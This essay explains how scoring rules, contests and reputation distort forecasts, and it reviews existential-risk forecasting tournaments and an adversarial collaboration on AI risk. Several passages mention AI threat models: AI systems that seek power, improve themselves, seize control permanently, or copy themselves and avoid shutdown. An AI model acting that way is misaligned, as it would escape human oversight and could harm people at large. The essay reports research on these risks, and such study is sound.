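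Proper scoring rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski and colleagues describe an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, which one person forecasts at 90 per cent and another at 51. On average, the forecast of 51 scores better under the Brier score, while the forecast of 90 scores better under the spherical score, which is also proper.

### Contests

Ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and whoever gets the best Brier score wins a prize, which is split equally if there is a tie. If they all report 70 per cent, each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them reports 100 per cent instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, so she can expect 70 per cent of the prize. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but the prize depends only on who scores best.

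She didn't need to go so far, since 71 per cent would have beaten nine reports of 70 just as surely. But her rivals can work this out too, and each has a reason to go a little higher than the rest. Once nearly everyone is at 100 per cent, a forecaster who alone reports 0 wins the whole prize with probability 0.3. The contest can settle with seven people reporting 100 per cent and three reporting 0. Everyone then has a one in ten chance of the prize and would reduce that chance by switching sides.

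Ten people who agree completely now seem to disagree as much as possible. Their average is still 70 per cent, so the forecasts are just as useful to an organiser who wants only the average, but they don't help one who wants to know whom to trust.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100 per cent. For instance, suppose a forecaster believes an event is 80 per cent likely and her rival honestly reports 90. If she reports 80, she will win only if the event doesn't happen. Reporting more than 90 raises her chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent. This exaggeration can make well-calibrated people look overconfident to readers who take their forecasts at face value, although readers who know about the rivalry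 can adjust for it.

A contest can even make it impossible for the best forecaster to win. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 50 per cent. Alice reports 50, Bob 90 and Charlie 10. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win.

People do play contests this way. Witkowski and colleagues recount how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results, hosted by the machine learning contest site Kaggle. He told the organisers that he had modelled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

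### Reputation

Most forecasters compete for a good reputation and the work it brings. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that this can distort forecasts in the opposite direction. In their model, everyone starts with the same expectation, and each forecaster also has private evidence. Once the outcome is known, the audience tries to judge the quality of each forecaster's evidence.

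Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent. One forecaster's own research points to 4 per cent, and she gives it as much weight as the common view, so her honest forecast is 3. An audience that believes she is honest will infer that her research pointed to 4. But she expects growth of 3 per cent, so she would look better informed if the audience thought her research had pointed to 3. She therefore reports 2.5, the forecast an honest person would give if their research pointed to 3. Her wish to seem well informed leads her to report a number closer to the common view, even if she never sees another forecaster's number.

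A shrewd audience will expect this and stop taking her number literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that no stable arrangement then conveys all her information. In one stable arrangement they worked out, she can credibly tell the audience only whether her evidence is above or below the common expectation. Her forecasts are no longer biased towards 2 per cent, but they are less precise than honest ones would be. A forecaster can therefore benefit from being vague even when she has no coalition to hold together.

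Contests make her exaggerate because few rivals will have guessed an outcome far from the common view, so if it occurs, the winners share the prize among fewer people. Each contestant therefore gives her own evidence more weight than it deserves. With a very large field and a prize for the closest forecast, the woman whose research points to 4 per cent would report about 3.2 per cent. The same evidence can lead her to report 3 per cent if she wants to be accurate, or 2.5 per cent if she wants to impress a trusting audience.

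The evidence on which motive dominates is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts tended to be too high, which fits the contest theory. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Participants were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they also behaved in ways that the standard theory doesn't predict.

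The pull towards the common view depends on the assumptions that forecasters don't know how talented they are and that the audience eventually sees the outcome. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people stray further from the common view. In an earlier model by Prendergast and Stole, which Ottaviani and Sørensen discuss, the audience never sees the outcome and forecasters are tempted to exaggerate. Audiences for forecasts of an AI catastrophe are in much the same position. If the theory carries over, it predicts bold estimates, but not whether they will be high or low.

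The 2006 model also leaves out forecasters who care what the audience does with the forecast, such as campaigners and companies. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers this kind of bias, reputation and contests in a single framework.

### A lottery that restores honesty

In the reputation model, forecasters report honestly again if the audience commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. Contests need a different remedy, because Witkowski and colleagues proved that honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy when reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible winners, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some false report must sometimes do as well as the true one.

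Their solution is to draw the winner by lot. Each of *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. After the event, the organisers reverse the Brier scores so that higher is better, and compare each forecaster's score with the average of everyone else's. Her chance rises or falls by 1/*n* of the difference. She can't change the others' scores, so her best strategy is to maximise her own expected score by reporting the probability she believes. In the contest with ten forecasters at 70 per cent, the one who switched to 100 would cut her chance of the prize from 10 per cent to 9.1.

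The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it also makes the result depend heavily on luck. With *n* forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten loses at least 80 per cent of the time. With many events, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent and there are enough of them, the best forecaster will almost certainly win the prize.

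The lottery may need a very large number of events to select a good forecaster reliably. Suppose the organisers of a contest with 100 entrants want to be 95 per cent sure of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest and the top score won, about 1,500 events would be enough to guarantee this, according to a formula from Frongillo and colleagues. With the lottery, their guarantee requires about 440,000 events, even after they cut the original requirement by a factor of 40. By comparison, Landgraf's basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events.

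Frongillo and colleagues proposed a lottery that needs far fewer events because it tolerates slightly dishonest reports. It is based on a machine learning method that keeps a small change in one forecast from having a large effect on who wins. A forecaster may still gain by shading her report slightly, but never by moving it more than a small, known distance from her belief. The number of events needed grows with the number of forecasters no faster than it would if everyone were honest.

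Witkowski and colleagues also showed that, under mild technical conditions, no contest that makes honesty strictly best can reliably favour whoever is more accurate by the logarithmic score, because that score's penalties have no upper limit. An organiser who wants to reward careful thinking about tiny probabilities must therefore pay people by some means other than such a contest. All these designs also require questions that events eventually settle. For distant risks, researchers have tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

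### Faults on forecasting platforms

Online forecasting platforms combine rankings, prizes and reputations. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined Metaculus, CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open, a public site from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. They found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell was not proper.

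The rule averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open and multiplied it by the share of that time for which she had an active forecast. This could reward her for misreporting her beliefs when a question could close early. Suppose a question is due to stay open for a year, and the forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the event will happen in two weeks' time, and that otherwise it won't happen at all. If it happens, the question closes and her early forecast makes up her whole score. If it doesn't, she can report 0 for the rest of the year, and those two weeks count for only 2/52 of her score, so an early forecast that was too high does little harm. She gets the best expected score by initially reporting 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74 per cent, even though she believes the chance is 10 per cent.

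Any question about whether a war, a resignation or an AI accident will occur before a deadline can have this structure. Sempere and Lawsen gave the example of a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts looked too high in this way. They didn't think people were cheating deliberately. Forecasters who treat their scores as feedback can learn the habit without noticing, and those who already have it rise on leaderboards.

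The fix is to weight each forecast by the question's planned length instead of its actual length, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it knew of the flaw and had raised it during the US intelligence tournament, but that other participants voted against fixing it. It said its private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

This fault probably doesn't overturn the case for superforecasters. In the examples that Sempere and Lawsen worked out, it gave an advantage of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent, while Good Judgment reported that the median of its superforecasters' forecasts had been 35 to 72 per cent more accurate than any rival research team's. Sempere and Lawsen were more cautious about the finding that pushing a crowd's average towards 0 or 1 improves it, since the faulty rule sometimes rewards doing so, but they guessed that the effect was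 small.

A proper scoring rule can still reward unhelpful behaviour when forecasters choose which questions to answer. Someone protecting an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20 and 80 per cent. Even if she knows the probability exactly, she should expect answering to worsen her average. Platforms that add up points instead reward people for copying the crowd's forecast on as many questions as possible. One forecaster who ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by doing this without any thought. The copied forecasts also make the crowd's forecast slower to react to news.

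Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their reasoning, since doing so helps their rivals. Rewards that make each forecaster try harder can therefore make the group's forecasts worse. Half of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 6 per cent or fewer of the questions they answered. One told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. A tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes attracted so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant.

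Long time horizons also distort forecasters' incentives. A forecaster on CSET-Foretell considered whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against one of three technology companies before 2025. He noted that a "yes" could earn him points soon, whereas a "no" would probably take five years to resolve, and wrote "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". A question about whether an AI disaster will happen by 2050 creates the same incentive, but with a much longer wait for a "no".

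Sempere and Lawsen suggested paying groups for their joint accuracy, awarding lottery tickets according to score, and basing prizes on many more questions. They simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. She raised her chance of a top-three finish from 13.5 to 17.3 per cent by misstating her uncertainty on two questions. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting any one of them was much smaller. These findings describe the platforms in 2021, and operators can change their rules at any time, so a ranking is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

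### Tetlock's experts

Television and newspaper commentators rarely have their predictions scored. Tetlock scored experts' predictions over almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and collected 82,361 predictions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

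Tetlock measured calibration and discrimination (another name for resolution). On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. Simple rules that projected the recent past into the future beat them, and formal statistical models beat them by much more. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins identifies thinking style as the one trait that separated better experts from worse ones. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything, did worse on both measures than "foxes", who combined many small ideas and changed their minds more readily.

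Experts who weighed arguments on both sides were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28), according to a passage from the book reproduced by Stafforini in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*. A correlation of 0.28 means that thinking style accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in prominence, so plenty of prominent experts must have been careful thinkers. A chapter summary by CXO Advisory also reports that prominence went with overconfidence, which is only one way of being inaccurate. The finding on fame is often put more strongly, as in a passage posted by Marquette University Law School that calls fame the only consistent predictor of accuracy, with more famous experts being less accurate.

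In The Jerusalem Post's *the problem with punditry*, Tetlock wrote that his results put sceptics about the media "closer to the truth" than optimists. The optimists expect competition for attention to weed out pundits with poor records, while the sceptics expect the media to favour pundits who cater to popular prejudice.

He thought the causes ran both ways, because overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. He told Knowledge at Wharton that experts who want media coverage shouldn't be diffident. Experimenters have since studied the appeal of confident advice directly. But he had promised his experts anonymity, so their answers to him couldn't win them an audience. If the prominent ones were overconfident even then, exaggeration for public effect can't fully explain it. They may have come to believe what they said on air, or producers may have picked people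 who were already too sure.

Anonymity also weakens Tetlock's study as a test of what experts can do. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that the experts had little incentive to perform at their best, since there was no formal competition and no public winners. The economist John Cochrane objected to the questions, as Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) reports. He argued that nobody does well at unconditional forecasts, such as next year's growth, and that hedgehogs are at their best on conditional ones, such as how growth would respond to a large stimulus. Many warnings about AI are also conditional, because they concern what will happen if companies build a certain kind of system without certain safeguards. Tetlock's results are therefore weaker evidence about prominent people who make such warnings.

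## Estimating risks that cannot be checked for decades

Tetlock could compare his experts' political and economic predictions with what happened. Most of today's forecasters will not live long enough to see forecasts about 2100 checked this way. Researchers have instead compared long-range estimates with the historical record, other skilled people's forecasts, and the same forecasters' results on short-range questions. They have also asked people who disagree to name events in the next few years that would change their minds.

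### History and arguments in steps

History is a fair guide to the risk of some catastrophes. Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and estimates that start from this record tend to be close together. Toby Ord put the natural risk over about a century at 0.01 per cent. In 2022 the median superforecaster put it at 0.0043 per cent by 2100, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. For AI, Ord gave 10 per cent and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Ord's estimate covered more outcomes than extinction, which explains part of the gap, but he and the superforecasters also had no past AI catastrophes to start from.

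Another approach is to divide the event into steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones happen. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically. He gave an 80 per cent chance that people will then have strong incentives to build and use them, and a 40 per cent chance that systems which don't seek power will be much harder to build than attractive systems which do. Finally, he gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems in use will seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 14 per cent chance that all four steps happen.

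Readers can see which step they dispute, but small disagreements add up to a large one when the steps are multiplied. Someone who is 10 percentage points more worried than Carlsmith at every step gets an overall risk of 25 per cent, and someone who is 10 points less worried gets 6. A long chain of steps also makes the outcome at its end look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety. If human survival depends on five safeguards that each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent.

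### Predicting other people's predictions

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger rewards. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer honestly can best predict their answer by doing the same research. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

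Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable if all three give it, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone believes that hard work leads to the same number, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs forecasters who care about their reputation for careful work.

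Reciprocal scoring can also be used to estimate a policy's effects. Forecasts of a pandemic's death toll "if the government requires masks" can mislead, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives may therefore predict more deaths with a mask requirement than without one. Forecasts of AI risk "if governments license AI developers" could mislead in the same way, since a frightening accident might prompt the licensing. Karger and colleagues instead asked forecasters to suppose that a policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 COVID-19 policies or bundles of policies would affect American deaths, and the researchers judged that the resulting recommendations held up well in hindsight.

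The researchers also tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by getting close to the real outcomes, another competed by getting close to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and the third entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't matter. The two competing groups' central estimates were almost equally accurate, with median scores 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations better than the prize-draw group's average. The prize-draw group's own median was 0.34 better than that average, because a few very poor forecasts had lowered the average. When the researchers also scored the ranges that people gave, those who had aimed at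 the real outcomes did slightly better.

The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts of distant events. The superforecasters were competing to match real outcomes four weeks away, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well was probably close to the truth too. When two groups predict each other's forecasts for 2100, neither is scored against real outcomes.

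### How the method can reward conformity

A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't has a reason to leave it out of her answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of an untranslated article in an uncommon language. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This works for facts that anyone would recognise as important once they found them. It works less well for unusual interpretations of facts that everyone already has, which much of the dispute about AI involves.

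Forecasters also face a problem when they share a starting estimate. Suppose everyone has read that pandemics will kill 100 million people in the next century. One forecaster's own research points to 300 million, and she gives the two figures equal weight, so her estimate is 200 million. She therefore expects the other group's research to point to 200 million on average. If they weigh it against the published figure as she did, they will report 150 million, so she should report that too. But if she expects them to reason in the same way, she should lower her report to 125 million, then to about 112 million, and so on toward 100 million, the number they all had before doing any research.

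This slide is smaller when forecasters also want to be right. If they all care equally about being close to the truth and close to each other, the woman with the unusual research settles at about 167 million, still below the 200 million she believes. Karger and colleagues' proof that honesty is the best strategy avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. They cite an earlier result by Waggoner and Chen that paying people to agree elicits what is common knowledge among them. When one profession dismisses a risk that another community takes for granted, common knowledge within either group may be little more than that group's opinion.

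Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest gains in accuracy, limited to the next one to five years, could save a great many lives. The method's supporters don't claim that it can predict the distant future.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects related to catastrophic risk. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams, and finally each team read a summary of another team's reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts after each stage.

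For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Only their predictions of others' answers counted towards their reciprocal score, so they could state an unpopular belief without losing money, although they gained nothing directly if it was well founded. The institute also offered prizes for written reasons, aiming to reward persuasion only when it made people's forecasts more accurate, as far as anyone could measure accuracy for such questions.

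In the AI forecasts, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000, so it didn't require everyone to die, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
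| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates of AI risk by 2100 were about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

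Participants who gave low estimates for AI argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because people would defend themselves and millions live in remote places that an AI system would have little reason to attack. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI system might improve itself until it found a way, and would need to succeed only once. Different views about when AGI will arrive explain some of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent on the same assumption, so it was still six times as high.

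Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds during four months of argument. In the forum discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by the time it came. This participant also felt no connection with a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls to examine assumptions together, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

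The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The commenter suggested that experts who agreed to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, they may have been more worried than typical experts in their fields.

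Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested a less flattering explanation for the stalemate. Instead of weighing the evidence methodically, participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when any embarrassing result was further away. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

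The first pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger will begin when AI surpasses humans in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. The overestimates are harder to excuse, because participants could have corrected them by paying attention to their opponents. They suggest the most worried people had spent much of their time among others who shared their views.

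People who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. But people often assume that others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the group's median can predict it well without knowing any more about AI. The result therefore doesn't show that the best judges of the risk were the least worried. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

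### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

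Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it still didn't beat the method that extended the trend.

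The averages hide large errors in both directions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred on three language-model tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
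| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent. If they are, multiplying the probabilities makes the combined outcome about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in AI led to all four, and if they are counted as one result, the ratio is only about 2.5.

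On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters and, unlike on AI, overestimated progress. They expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was about 0.01 million. The experts were also more optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. A general tendency to expect rapid technological change would make the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so the AI results alone don't show that they understood AI better.

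The results did not show whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The results therefore don't justify dismissing the worried forecasters as poor forecasters, or treating the superforecasters' low figures as more credible because of their records. Some other evidence weakly supports the higher estimates. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed them because he agreed with them.

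Experts' estimates of the danger also didn't rise in line with the surprises. Assuming rapid AI progress, the 2026 survey's median estimates for a similar catastrophe were 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. These were no higher than the medians for the tournament's AI experts, who had made no such assumption. The two panels were made up of different people, so the comparison can't show whether anyone changed their mind. An expert can be badly surprised by how fast AI improves without becoming more worried, if she also sees more effort going into safety or thinks capable systems have turned out easier to control than she feared.

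The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The tournament covered many risks, so its participants could give AI only part of their attention. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to discuss AI alone. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half the participants were sceptical of AI risk and half were concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open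 Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. The concerned group's median is therefore weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to greater attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, rather than to the discussion.

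Scholars in other fields report more changes of mind, though they may be overstating them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that nobody's had, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which the 22 forecasters couldn't do for 2100.

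The researchers found little sign that the two sides misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, the median was 30 per cent among sceptics and 40 per cent in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

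These figures depend on how the institute defined the danger. It counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity died out, or if the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to the report's focus on extinction, which he thought much less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. Josh Rosenberg, a co-author, answered that the institute had also asked for the chance that more than 60 per cent of humans would die within five years. The two sides were still far apart on that question, with medians of 32 and 1 per cent. Greenblatt replied that the institute's definition of existential catastrophe still covered only about a quarter of the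 AI catastrophes he expected, because AI systems might seize control permanently while the economy boomed and many people survived. Rosenberg said that the institute had struggled to write questions about such outcomes that someone could settle.

The sides also differed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought about what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived.

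David Mathers, a superforecaster who hadn't taken part, argued in the same thread that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought that if careful people study such an argument for many hours and remain unconvinced, others shouldn't put much trust in it either. Alex Lawsen, who had taken part, replied that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they disagreed, so their resistance is weaker evidence than a random group's would be. He added that the concerned side had summarised its own position as the view that many things must go right for humanity to survive. On that view, the sceptics' position is the one that depends on a long chain of steps. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts on the sceptical side, agreed that the selection mattered but still found it informative that so many hours of debate hadn't raised the sceptics' estimates by even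 a few points.

Sanders is right that this is evidence, but it applies to both groups. The concerned experts also heard the best case that nine superforecasters could make, and their median fell only to 20 per cent. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn by 2030 was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because a change of mind among trusted people would suggest important new evidence. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds, a group can keep an estimate that many of its members privately doubt.

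### What a crux is worth

Participants spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theory, while several years without these abilities appearing would reassure the concerned participants.

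To illustrate the value of a crux, the report describes a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent. She gives the crux a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, and otherwise she will raise it to 29.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

The Brier score gives a rough way to compare the value of the crux with that of an oracle who could tell her whether AI would cause a catastrophe. If her estimate is right, its expected score is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The oracle would reduce this to zero, and learning the answer to the crux would reduce it to 0.2 × 0.062 × 0.938 + 0.8 × 0.297 × 0.703, or about 0.179. The answer is therefore worth about 5 per cent as much to her as the oracle. On the institute's own measure, at least half the participants in each group had a question worth 5 to 10 per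 cent of an oracle, which is quite a lot for a question that closes seventy years before the event.

Resolving a crux may inform both sides without bringing their estimates closer together. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 25 per cent and a sceptic at 1 per cent agree on how likely the crux is. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so the expected gap between them can't shrink. It can shrink only if they disagree on how likely the crux is.

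Suppose a concerned forecaster puts a long-term risk at 25 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent, and they also disagree about a near-term event that bears on it. The concerned forecaster gives the event a 60 per cent chance, and would move to 31 per cent on the risk if it happened and 16 per cent if it didn't. The sceptic gives the event a 20 per cent chance, and would move to 3 or 0.5 per cent. If the event's true chance is 40 per cent, halfway between their forecasts, their estimates of the risk will average 22 and 1.5 per cent once the outcome is known. The average gap will have narrowed from 24 points to 20.5 because each was partly wrong about the chance of the event.

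The participants disagreed too little about the near future for this to narrow their disagreement much. The institute calculated that the METR question would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent. People who disagree widely should perhaps expect this, because they would probably have already found any single question that could close most of the gap.

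The two sides mostly found different questions informative. The best questions for concerned participants were about research on aligning AI with human purposes, while the best for sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Neither group would learn much about the risk by looking at AI's economic effects in the next few years or at most measures of what AI can do. This helps explain why the surprising test results of 2025 were a poor guide to whose estimate for 2100 was better.

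### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a probability deserves trust when it is based on past cases, as with car insurance, or on a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. In their view, extinction estimates have neither basis and are personal judgements expressed as numbers, and a government that restricts what people may do should have reasons that don't depend on a contested hunch. They also doubted that a good record on ordinary questions carries over to rare events.

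Testing forecasts of rare events takes a very long record. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated events and none happens, her forecasts may well be right, since correct forecasts would produce that result 37 per cent of the time. It would take about 300 such events, with none happening, for that figure to fall to 5 per cent, and many more to tell whether someone can distinguish 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent. Hardly anyone has a record that long. Researchers could build one from large sets of unlikely short-range events, but forecasters would still have some history to go on for those events.

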